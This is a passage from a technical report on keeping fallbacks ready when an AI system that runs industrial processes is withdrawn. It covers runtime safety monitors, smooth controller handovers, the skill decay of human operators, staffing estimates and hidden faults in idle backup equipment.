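For speed, the team skipped the prediction in the second step and checked only the current state. This caused no failures in their experiments, but they warn that one bad command could carry a system out of the recoverable region before the next check.

A test on a delivery robot shows how much that prediction can matter. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) injected steering faults and required the robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting one 50-millisecond control cycle ahead kept all 4,000 runs within the limit. On the real robot, the same setting allowed deviations of 5 to 11 metres, depending on the bend and the fallback controller. Only predicting 15 cycles (0.75 seconds)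 ahead kept every configuration within the limit, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

The longer prediction had to make up for physical effects missing from the equations, probably including wheel slip and slow motors. Computing speed was not the cause, since the switching decision took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and at most 4.13 milliseconds over 81,749 cycles. For a plant, this suggests that the delay d should include the time the valves and pumps take to respond, which may be far longer than the time the software needs to decide.

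Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot two fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that recovered sooner. In simulation, having both let the main controller stray a little further before the monitor had to intervene. However, an additional fallback can also add a new way to fail. On the real robot, with a prediction of ten cycles, each fallback was safe when used alone, but with both in use the robot broke the limit three times, on two of the three bends tested, when the system switched directly to the faster one.

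In the final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track. The fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Three runs are not much evidence, and interventions this short don't show how a fallback would manage for 19 days.

These machines are also much simpler than an industrial plant. The pendulum has four state variables and the robot's model has two, yet verifying a single fallback controller for the robot took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Nesti and colleagues note that some of these calculations become impractical as the number of variables grows. A chemical plant with hundreds of interacting measurements would therefore probably need a cruder, more cautious estimate of its recoverable region.

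Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, paired a neural network with a verified controller for a microgrid, a small local power network. They reported that the system stayed safe even when the neural network was attacked. In telecoms, by contrast, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops: State of the Art, Research Challenges and the Missing Runtime Assurance Layer* (2026), a survey of AI-run networks, describes runtime assurance as a missing layer. It adds that when many controllers each have their own fallback, designers must also show that the controllers are safe in combination, which is considerably harder.

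*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a different kind of protection for larger grids in simulation. An AI proposes actions, and a shield with fixed rules tries each one in a fast simulation and filters out the unsafe ones. The shield is useful while the AI is running, but it isn't necessarily a fallback, because it has no proposals to filter once the AI is gone. Kim and colleagues describe one family of safety filters that uses a backup controller only to work out the limits and never sends the backup's commands to the equipment. An operator who buys a "safety layer" should therefore find out whether it can run the process alone.

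### What keeps a fallback controller hot

A hot fallback needs current measurements from the process. In the pendulum system, the protected half of the computer reads the sensors and passes the readings to the neural network, so the fallback does not depend on the AI for data. If the fallback received its readings through the AI's platform instead, withdrawing the AI could cut them off.

The fallback also needs current information about what the equipment is doing. Many industrial controllers add two terms together, one proportional to the present error and one based on a running total of past errors. Suppose an AI is holding a valve at 60% open while such a controller runs in the background. The controller's output doesn't move the valve, so it doesn't affect the error, and the running total can drift a long way. If the controller's output is 20% at the moment of the switch, the valve jumps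 from 60% open to 20%.

Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, a handover without a jump in the output. While on standby, the fallback controller keeps resetting its running total to match the valve's actual position. If the AI has the valve at 60 and the proportional term is 10, the fallback sets its total to 50. Its first command after the switch is then 10 + 50 = 60, the valve's current position, and it moves the valve gradually from there.

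Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a related method for hotel cooling. Their AI may move a chilled-water valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, counted from the last command the valve carried out, whichever controller sent it. This would let the AI start from wherever the conventional controller left off, but so far the AI has only run in shadow mode on 104 units, where the system logs its advice without acting on it. If the same limit applied in the other direction, a conventional controller would take six cycles, or about half an hour, to move a valve from 80% to 20%.

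Half an hour may be acceptable for a hotel room, but a smooth handover is dangerous if the AI has just put the equipment in the wrong position. In the worked example, suppose that the fallback moves u steadily from 1 to −1 over a time r instead of reversing it at once. The starting value must then satisfy

x₀ < 2(1 − e⁻ʳ)/r − 1

For r = 0.5, the limit is 0.57, whereas an instant reversal would have allowed any value up to 1. A plant may therefore need a smooth handover for planned withdrawals and an abrupt one for emergencies, with a clear rule for choosing between them.

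Blending the two controllers' commands is another way to soften the change. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out, which also makes safety hard to prove. In the worked example, an equal mixture of 1 and −1 gives u = 0, so nothing opposes the deviation and it grows.

### Running but useless

A fallback that is powered, synchronised and quick can still fail if it shares a fault with the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computers remain exposed to correlated faults and design errors, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the number of shared failures.

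Sensors are a weak point. With a delay of 0.1, the monitor in the worked example should act before x reaches 0.81. If its sensor reads 0.2 too low, it will switch when x is really 1.01, and no controller can bring the process back from there, even though the software would show a flawless handover. On their second test machine, a small rover, Nesti and colleagues based the monitor and the fallback on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and not on the rover's camera, because cameras estimate distance less accurately. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. However, the neural network steered by the same lidar, so a lidar fault could have given both controllers wrong readings.

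Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024), a web page from a company that sells AI control for industrial cooling, lists sensor drift among the faults that return a site to its local controls. This handover is the right response if the AI is more sensitive to the fault than the local controller, but it does not correct the error if the local controller reads the same drifting sensor. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance led by the US cybersecurity agency, mentions "alternative sensor output" as one safeguard where AI changes control logic. This could be a separate temperature probe wired directly to the fallback controller.

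Networks need similar separation. The pendulum and rover each ran the AI and the fallback on a single board, separated by a hypervisor, software that keeps programs apart as if they were on different computers. On the rover, only the AI's side had internet access. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the speed the AI could request, the fallback's limits still slowed the rover near walls. But a burnt-out power supply on the shared board would presumably have stopped both sides.

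Outdated tuning is harder to notice than a dead sensor or a lost network. According to Ali and colleagues, building management systems drive cooling valves with conventional loops that installers tune once, at commissioning. Their own AI is designed to learn every night from new data, so it can adapt as pipes foul, fans wear and rooms change use over several years, while the fallback keeps its original settings.

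In the worked example, a fallback that applies u = −2x gives dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, so any small deviation dies away. If fouling reduces the effect of the control to 40% of its original strength, the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, and the deviation grows even though the fallback is working as designed. Retuning would solve the problem only for values of x between −0.4 and 0.4, because the equipment has become weaker. An AI that compensates well for the fouling may mask the change until someone withdraws the AI.

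The AI may also move the process into conditions the fallback was not tuned for. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind's 2018 account of the Google system, a data-centre operator recalls that the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. A fallback tuned for the usual water temperature would have to start from this colder water if it took over in winter. DeepMind had kept the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

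Shadow mode could help to detect both problems. Before an AI takes control, Ali and colleagues measure how far its advice differs from the commands that the building's existing controls send. After the AI takes over, an operator could log the commands that the fallback would have sent and compare them with the AI's. A growing gap would suggest that the fallback needs retuning, or that the AI has found a better way to run the plant. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because only a period in control can show that a fallback still works. Ali and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their AI, since only a live trial can show whether it outperforms the existing controls.

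### What operators of AI cooling have published

According to DeepMind, Google's 2018 cooling system would "transfer seamlessly" to the site's ordinary rules when staff took it out of AI control. The AI was saving about 30% of the energy on average, so returning to those rules would have raised energy use by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The fallback would still have cooled the servers, providing close to full service with a higher electricity bill.

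In 2022, researchers tested a successor in two commercial buildings with Trane, a supplier of building equipment and controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI as setting targets for the existing controllers. When the AI found no safe action, it handed control back to the buildings' sequence of operations, the written rules that had run the cooling before. This design relies on the AI to detect its own limits, so it helps with ordinary difficulties but not when the operator no longer trusts the AI. The survey counts the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

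Equinix, a data-centre company, uses AI to adjust the temperature and humidity of the airflow at sites in Frankfurt and Singapore. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), the company's own account, reports savings of 900 megawatt-hours a year in Frankfurt. Every recommendation passes through a gateway, which translates it for the local systems and discards it if it would take the site outside safe limits. The local systems presumably then keep working to their previous targets. Benitez explains how the gateway rejects a single recommendation, but not how staff would withdraw the AI entirely or how long that would take.

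Phaidra is more specific about what starts a handover. Besides sensor drift, its page lists lost connections, wrongly configured limits and cyberattacks. It also describes a heartbeat signal, a manual kill switch and a programmed sequence that remains as the fallback. "Seamless" may well be accurate for a cooling plant that changes slowly, but neither Phaidra nor DeepMind reports how often handovers have succeeded or gives a switchover time that an engineer could compare with a time budget.

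Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings reported for AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. An operator who wants to know what a month on the fallback controller would cost therefore has to measure it at their own site.

Data-centre cooling suits automatic fallback because the AI adjusts targets for conventional controllers that already work. Simplex depends on having such a controller. The valves in Yokogawa's JSR trial had none, so their fallback was a human operator.

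## Human operators as the fallback

An operator who takes over a process from an AI has to be at the controls, know what the process is doing and be able to run it by hand. A control room can meet one of these conditions without the others. Suppose two operators have watched an AI run a distillation column for three years. They are there at all hours, but they may not know why the AI chose the present valve positions, and they may not have moved the valves themselves since it arrived. The room looks like a hot standby because it is always staffed, but the operators may be out of practice at running the column by hand.

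### Present, informed and practised

The standby tiers fit people better if each condition is graded separately. No published standard appears to grade staff this way, so the table is an inference.

| Condition | Hot | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | At the controls | On site or on call | Off the rota, retired or not yet hired |
| Knowledge of the current state | Has followed the process closely this shift | Can catch up from records and a briefing | Does not know how the AI has been running the plant |
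| Manual skill | Has run the process by hand recently | Needs a refresher | Has lost the skill or never learned it |

The delays add up because operators usually have to arrive before they can catch up, and catch up before they can make good decisions. A crew that is hot on presence and knowledge but cold on skill is therefore a cold standby overall.

Even skilled staff can take a while to catch up. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, mainly to work out what the process would do next and how they would respond. Someone who has to act sooner must act on very little information. If catching up takes that long, a skilled operator who is already in the room could be too slow for the distillation column that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, but fast enough for a reservoir with hours of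 water in it.

Operators may have more to catch up on when they take over from an AI. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) discuss ports where an AI could carry on alone if remote staff lost their connection. They argue that staff who regain control need to understand what the AI did in their absence, and they propose research into logs that staff could review. A plant operator could use the same kind of log if it survives the AI's withdrawal, but one stored on the AI supplier's platform may not.

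### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need to take over from it. Designers who see operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, but leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over in abnormal conditions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. When operators have to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job needs more skill than usual at a time when lack of practice has left them less skilled.

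Operators need fine judgement because too large a correction can make a deviation worse. Suppose an operator responds to a deviation e with a correction k times the right size, which leaves a deviation of (1 − k)e. With k = 1, one correction is enough. With k = 1.5, a deviation of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, and gradually dies away. With k = 2.2, it becomes −12, then 14.4, and keeps growing. Bainbridge describes the same contrast in studies of process operators, where experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An operator who causes such a swing may also find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

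Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. She also expected the problem to get worse, because the first people to supervise automated plants still had skills from running them by hand, which their successors would lack.

Her paper drew its argument from existing research and did not measure how fast operators lose their skills. CISA and its partner agencies raised the same concern in 2025, warning that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage.

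### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest review of how skills fade without use, is a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills involving physical movement. A similar analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), had only 189 data points. In the 2025 analysis, people who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who has not run a plant by hand for a year might therefore work fast enough to seem competent while making many more mistakes.

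Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, which comes to 0.48 over six months. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop would take a person from the middle of a newly trained group to about its 32nd percentile.

These averages are a rough guide to control-room work. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, reports that nearly half of the gaps between training and testing were a week or less, so the estimates for longer periods rest on fewer studies. Accuracy held up better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, which is mildly encouraging for plant operators. But the analysis excluded purely verbal knowledge, so it may be a poorer guide to diagnosing faults, which is much of an operator's job.

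Skill loss may not be steady either. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared groups of emergency physicians at different times after they practised rare procedures on a simulator. Performance was 15% lower after half a year, then stayed level for a long period. By four years it had fallen to the level of physicians without the training. A test one year after training would not have predicted the later drop.

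### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of people who supervise automation and must sometimes replace it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. The group's hand control and instrument scanning were nevertheless mostly intact.

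The pilots did worse on thinking tasks. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer and recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings. None of them had been practising the older navigation method. During that part of the test, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from the correct altitude in 5 of 32 altitude assignments, and their average error in those 5 was 4,686 feet.

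This pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills survived well, but their thinking skills deteriorated. This suggests that a plant operator may remember how to move a valve long after losing the skill of choosing the right one.

How closely people watch the automation may affect how well they keep their skills. The 747 pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the automation fully on, compared with 6.9% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This is a correlation among 16 volunteers, so it does not prove that closer attention would have preserved their skills.

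Volunteers may also be better pilots than average, so an airline randomly scheduled almost all of the 57 participants in Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Each had to land by hand in the early morning after the autopilot failed. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence test, as did two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6.

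If staying within those limits counts as a successful start, the start probability was 74% for the captains and 93% for the first officers. Lack of practice is a likely reason for the gap, but the captains were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions on decisions rather than manual flying. Both groups attended four simulator sessions a year, so regular sessions alone did not guarantee a safe takeover, and what people practise in them probably matters too.

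### Taking the wheel and steadying the car

Research on automated driving has measured how long people take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control on a motorway when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and their slowest takeover took almost 26. When drivers had a reading task, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds.

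Drivers who take back the wheel from an automated system still need time to regain steady control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Steering was also steadier when the change came at a predictable time, which gives some support for warning operators before a planned withdrawal.

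These times are a poor guide for a plant manager. Most drivers had years of practice driving by hand and could see most of what they needed to know on the road ahead, while a plant operator faces dozens of readings from equipment that may be kilometres away. The gap between taking control and having stable control does carry over, so a drill that stops timing when someone presses "manual" will understate the switchover time.

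### Doctors who work without their AI

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, since flight computers and driving automation do not always use machine learning. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctor's success rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

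In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the centres introduced AI, a trial schedule set the days on which it was used. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

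Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme during the later period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, which nearly doubled the number of examinations. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as often happens by chance alone. Detection was only 25.3% even with the AI switched on. If the doctors had lost their skill but nothing else had changed, we might expect the AI to have made up more of the difference.

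Later work has not confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. This is much closer to a withdrawal than the Polish schedule of alternating days. Six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

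The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, it is consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was withdrawn.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which covered more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years, also found no decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved without the AI. But the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI.

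These doctors still steered the camera themselves during colonoscopies every day, and the AI only pointed things out. They were in a similar position to a grid engineer who gets advice from an AI but still makes the decisions. When an AI controls a plant directly, the operator may get no manual practice for years, so the studies of unused skills are probably a better guide to that case.

### Studies of control-room staff

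There is little research on plant operators themselves. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 people a simulated process control task to compare three kinds of refresher: practice, testing and mental rehearsal. The task resembles plant work more than flying does, but the participants learned it for the experiment and did not have years of experience on a real plant.

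In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry virtual-reality refresher sessions on emergencies. The trainees then made fewer errors and responded faster. In a separate study, 45 people practised teamwork in three short sessions at their workplace. The researchers note that the chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

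In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone tried out ways to measure skill loss with five military air traffic controllers, who also work in a live control room. None of these studies followed experienced operators through years of AI control and then withdrew the AI, so any estimate of how well such a crew would perform is extrapolated, mostly from cockpit studies.

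Some of that extrapolation is reasonable. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, and the difference between hand skills and thinking skills appears in two studies of pilots more than 40 years apart. Conditions in a plant also often change more slowly than during an aircraft's landing approach, so operators may have time to think. But airlines test their pilots several times a year in accurate simulators, while a small waterworks may have no simulator. A figure such as 74% could therefore be too high or too low for any particular plant.

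### How nuclear operators keep their licences

Under US nuclear rules, an operator's readiness lapses without regular shifts. 10 CFR 55.53 requires a licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague before returning to the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

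In terms of the standby tiers, an operator whose licence has lapsed is a fallback with a known preparation time of five 8-hour shifts. Few plans for manual operation state the preparation time this clearly.

The quarterly rule allows an operator to be away for more than five months. An operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June and meet the minimum for both quarters. Separate requalification rules require reactor operators to take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

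The shift requirement mainly keeps operators familiar with the plant. Hours count when an operator holds a required position on the crew and carries out its duties, even if those duties involve little manual control. If an AI-run waterworks copied only this rule, its staff could meet it by watching the AI for 60 hours a quarter. A more useful rule would count only the hours in which people ran the process themselves, and would add tests on simulated faults.

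### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take hands-on control for a short time in each shift. If that idea seemed laughable, she wrote, the plant must provide simulator practice instead. A very basic simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

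Scheduled hours without the AI let crews work with the real plant in its current condition. If each of a plant's five crews ran one 12-hour shift by hand every quarter, the plant would run without the AI for 240 hours a year, or 2.7% of the time. If it used 43% more energy during those hours, as Google's cooling would have done under its ordinary rules, its annual energy use would rise by about 1.2%. This is only a rough guide, because manual control might use more energy than those rules would.

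A simpler exercise follows from the finding about wandering attention. Before looking at the AI's next target, the operator writes down the target he or she would choose, then compares the two. The operator practises judgement this way without any risk to the process. But the exercise could become a routine that nobody thinks about. Bainbridge warned that people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are.

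A drill should record the first attempt, because a real withdrawal may allow only one. Tatel points out that people relearn a skill while researchers are testing it, so an average over ten attempts hides how badly the first one went. The drill should record both time and errors, because people can trade one for the other, and the two were only weakly related in the studies that measured both.

Existing rules and research do not support a single practice interval. US pilots lose the right to fly on instruments alone after six months without practice, but keep the right to fly by sight without passengers for almost two years. Reactor operators must meet a quarterly minimum. The meta-analysis found that half of the gain in accuracy was lost after 6.5 months, and Tatel found that even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy. This evidence supports practising every few months rather than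 every few years, with more practice in diagnosis than in moving controls, but it does not establish a precise safe limit, such as three months.

A plant could find its own interval by testing crews after different gaps and noting when their first attempts start to exceed the time budget. With five crews the results would be rough, but they would be specific to that plant.

### How many people manual control needs

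Practised operators are only useful if there are enough of them. A simple estimate for the control room is

operators needed = number of loops × minutes per adjustment ÷ minutes between adjustments

If an AI adjusts 40 control loops every five minutes, and a person needs one minute to check and set each loop, matching the AI would take eight operators (40 × 1 ÷ 5). If the process can tolerate an adjustment every 20 minutes, two operators are enough, though the plant will probably run less efficiently. If those two are out of practice and need two minutes per loop, the plant needs four. Lost skill therefore increases the number of operators needed as well as the number of mistakes. These estimates exclude anyone who has to drive to a pumping station and turn a valve.

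Filling one of these posts around the clock takes about 5.2 people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee may be available for about 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and training. A plant that keeps two operators on shift while the AI runs needs about ten employees, and one with four posts needs about 21. For comparison, US rules require four licensed operators on shift, two of them senior, at a site with one operating reactor.

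Overtime can fill part of the gap for a while. Staffing four posts around the clock for the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable would take 1,824 hours of work. Ten employees on 60-hour weeks could supply about 1,630, so they would fall short even if nobody became ill. On their normal 40-hour weeks, they could staff only two of the four posts around the clock.

Retirement makes the shortage permanent if nobody trains successors. If a tenth of the people who can run the plant by hand leave each year, fewer than half remain after seven years. Written procedures help only partly. Bainbridge argued that procedures cannot cover every possibility and that, without practical exercises, people understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom.

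Even with a long list of retired staff, a utility may not be able to call back enough operators. Suppose a utility needs six operators and has ten retired ones on its list, each with a 70% chance of being available and fit for work. The chance of finding at least six is 85%. If two of the ten move away, it drops to 55%. Both figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others', which would be wrong during an epidemic or a flood. The retired operators' knowledge may also be out of date if the plant has changed since they left.

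### When a simple controller is the better fallback

Practice on a live plant is risky. For example, if operators run a process by hand for 100 hours a year and cause one extra upset every 2,000 hours, practice causes 0.05 upsets a year. If the AI has to be withdrawn once in ten years, and practice raises the chance of a successful takeover from 75% to 95%, roughly the gap between the two groups of airline pilots, then practice prevents 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, failed takeovers a year. With these figures, practice is worthwhile only if a failed takeover does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an upset during practice.

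Operators can often practice manual control on the live plant, because they can choose a quiet day and keep the AI ready to resume control. But if a mistake could release toxic gas, a simulator is the better place to practice.

For some processes, people are too slow to be the fallback, however much they practise. In the worked example of a deviation that feeds its own growth, a seven-minute delay left the AI no safe operating point, so an operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation could not take over in time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reserves some power-grid tasks for automation because people are physically too slow, and adds that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. Bainbridge went further and argued that a process should not exist if its failure would be unacceptable and would develop within seconds, and nobody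 can build a reliable automatic response.

A conventional controller does not get bored or forget. Its tuning can go out of date, but engineers can check the tuning more easily than the judgement of a crew that has not run the plant for two years. Where a suitable controller exists, it would usually be a mistake to hand the process to an unpractised person instead.

People are more useful in situations the designers did not foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a weakness, makes procedures and automation workable. An operator can notice that two sensors disagree and phone the pumping station to ask what the gauge there shows, while a fixed controller will keep acting on the reading it has.

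Many plants could use both a simple controller and human operators. The controller would hold the process steady or shut it down as soon as the AI is withdrawn, and the operators would take 30 minutes to catch up before making larger decisions. The operators would be a warm standby behind a hot one. The plant would need fewer people with fast manual reactions, but it would still need people who understand the process well enough to choose new targets when the weather, demand or raw material changes, as would probably happen over 19 days.

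## Older equipment kept idle: hidden faults and testing

The simple controller that holds a plant steady after an AI system is withdrawn may be the one the AI replaced. If the old equipment is left in place but switched off, as a seemingly inexpensive fallback, it can break without anyone noticing. When a working pump seizes, the pressure drops and operators notice within minutes, but a seized idle pump can go undetected for months, until someone needs it.

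### How long a fault stays hidden

The chance of finding the equipment broken depends on how often hidden faults arise and how often someone looks for them. Let λ be the average number of hidden faults a year and T the time between tests, in years. Assume for now that every test finds every fault and that staff repair it at once. The chance that the equipment is broken t years after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so the average is halfway between:

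average unavailability ≈ λT ÷ 2

Unavailability is the share of time that equipment would not work if needed. An old controller that develops 0.2 hidden faults a year, or one every five years, is unavailable about 10% of the time with annual testing (0.2 × 1 ÷ 2) and about 0.8% of the time with monthly testing. If nothing else can go wrong, the probability that it starts when needed is therefore about 90% with annual testing and 99% with monthly testing.

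The chance that this controller is broken rises between tests, reaching about 18% just before an annual test. The shortcut also becomes inaccurate when tests are rare. For five years without a test, it gives an average of 50%, while the exact formula gives 37%. By the end of those five years, the chance that the controller is broken is 63%.

The rate of 0.2 hidden faults a year is invented, but a plant could plausibly reach it. Suppose engineers make ten changes a year to the sensors, network or software around the old controller, and each change has a 2% chance of breaking the controller's connection to the process. Those changes would produce an average of 0.2 hidden faults a year, even if nothing inside the cabinet wears out. For such a plant, testing the old controller after each change would be better than testing it on fixed dates.

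### Tests that miss faults and tests that cause them

Few tests check everything. An engineer may switch the old controller on and see that its lights and readings look right, without letting it move a valve. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) uses E for the share of faults that such a partial test can detect. The remaining faults wait for a full test. If partial tests are T years apart and full tests τ years apart, the average becomes roughly

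EλT ÷ 2 + (1 − E)λτ ÷ 2

For the same controller, suppose that a monthly test detects 70% of faults and an annual full test detects the rest. The average chance that the controller has a hidden fault when it is needed is then 0.6% + 3%, or 3.6%, more than four times the 0.8% expected if the monthly test detected every fault. Most of the risk comes from faults that the monthly test cannot detect, so running it weekly would hardly help. If the plant never runs a full test, the chance that at least one of those faults is present reaches 26% after five years.

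Testing also takes equipment out of use and can damage it. If each test makes the fallback unavailable for a time d, it adds d ÷ T to the average. If each test has a chance c of leaving behind a new fault, such as a valve that someone forgot to reopen, and nobody notices until the next test, it adds c however often the tests take place. With tests that detect everything, the total is about

λT ÷ 2 + d ÷ T + c

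Under this formula, the best test interval is √(2d ÷ λ). With 0.2 faults a year and an eight-hour test, that comes to 35 days. Monthly testing gives 1.9% plus c, while weekly testing gives 4.9% plus c because the controller spends so much time under test. If staff can abandon a test and put the controller into service within minutes, d is much smaller and frequent testing makes the controller unavailable for less time.

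### Start failures in emergency diesel generators

Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants are among the best-documented idle machines. They stay off until the plant loses outside power, then have to start quickly to power safety equipment. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), prepared for the US nuclear regulator, gives yearly counts of failures and attempts. The rates below are calculated from the totals for 2015 to 2024.

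| What went wrong | Count, 2015–2024 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did not start | 85 in 39,194 starts | 0.22% |
| Started, but did not take the load or run for the first hour | 88 in 34,094 attempts | 0.26% |
| Stopped after the first hour | 86 in 74,826 hours | 0.11% an hour |
| Out of service for testing, maintenance or repair | 261,045 hours in 19.1 million | 1.4% of the time |

Operators have to test often to achieve a start probability as high as 99.8%. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) covers 234 of these generators and finds that tests typically account for over 95% of starts. Each generator starts 16 or 17 times a year, about once every three weeks.

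The same 99.8% may not apply to a generator that staff test only once a year. If every start failure comes from a fault that develops while the machine is idle, the figures imply about 0.036 hidden faults per generator per year. With annual testing, about 1 test in 28 would then fail, instead of 1 in 460. If the strain of starting causes the failures, the test interval matters much less. Both causes probably contribute, but the failure counts alone are not enough to determine how much each does.

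Good test results might not carry over to real emergencies, when staff have had no chance to prepare. In the 2023 study, Ma checked 597 starts between 2003 and 2022 that followed an actual loss of voltage. None failed, compared with 1.3 failures expected at the usual rate. This is reassuring, although the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

Start failures make up only a third of the 259 failures in the table's first three rows. A quick test, in which the crew starts the engine and switches it off once it is running, would have missed most of the rest.

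The share of time the generators are out of use for maintenance is about six times the share of start attempts that fail. Maintenance can also introduce faults. Ma lists human error, mainly in maintenance and operating procedures, among the most likely causes of failure. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, according to Nuclear Engineering International, foreign material caused an engine cylinder to fail and the generator to trip during a routine test. The test revealed the problem when nobody needed the power.

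Finding a fault helps only if there is time to repair it. Between 2013 and 2022, half of the unplanned generator outages lasted longer than 14.7 hours, and the average was 33.9 hours. An operator with two days' notice of an AI withdrawal could test an idle fallback, find a fault and have a fair chance of fixing it. Anthropic's customers had less than five hours' notice in June 2026, too little for a typical repair of this kind.

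### Two units, one running and one waiting

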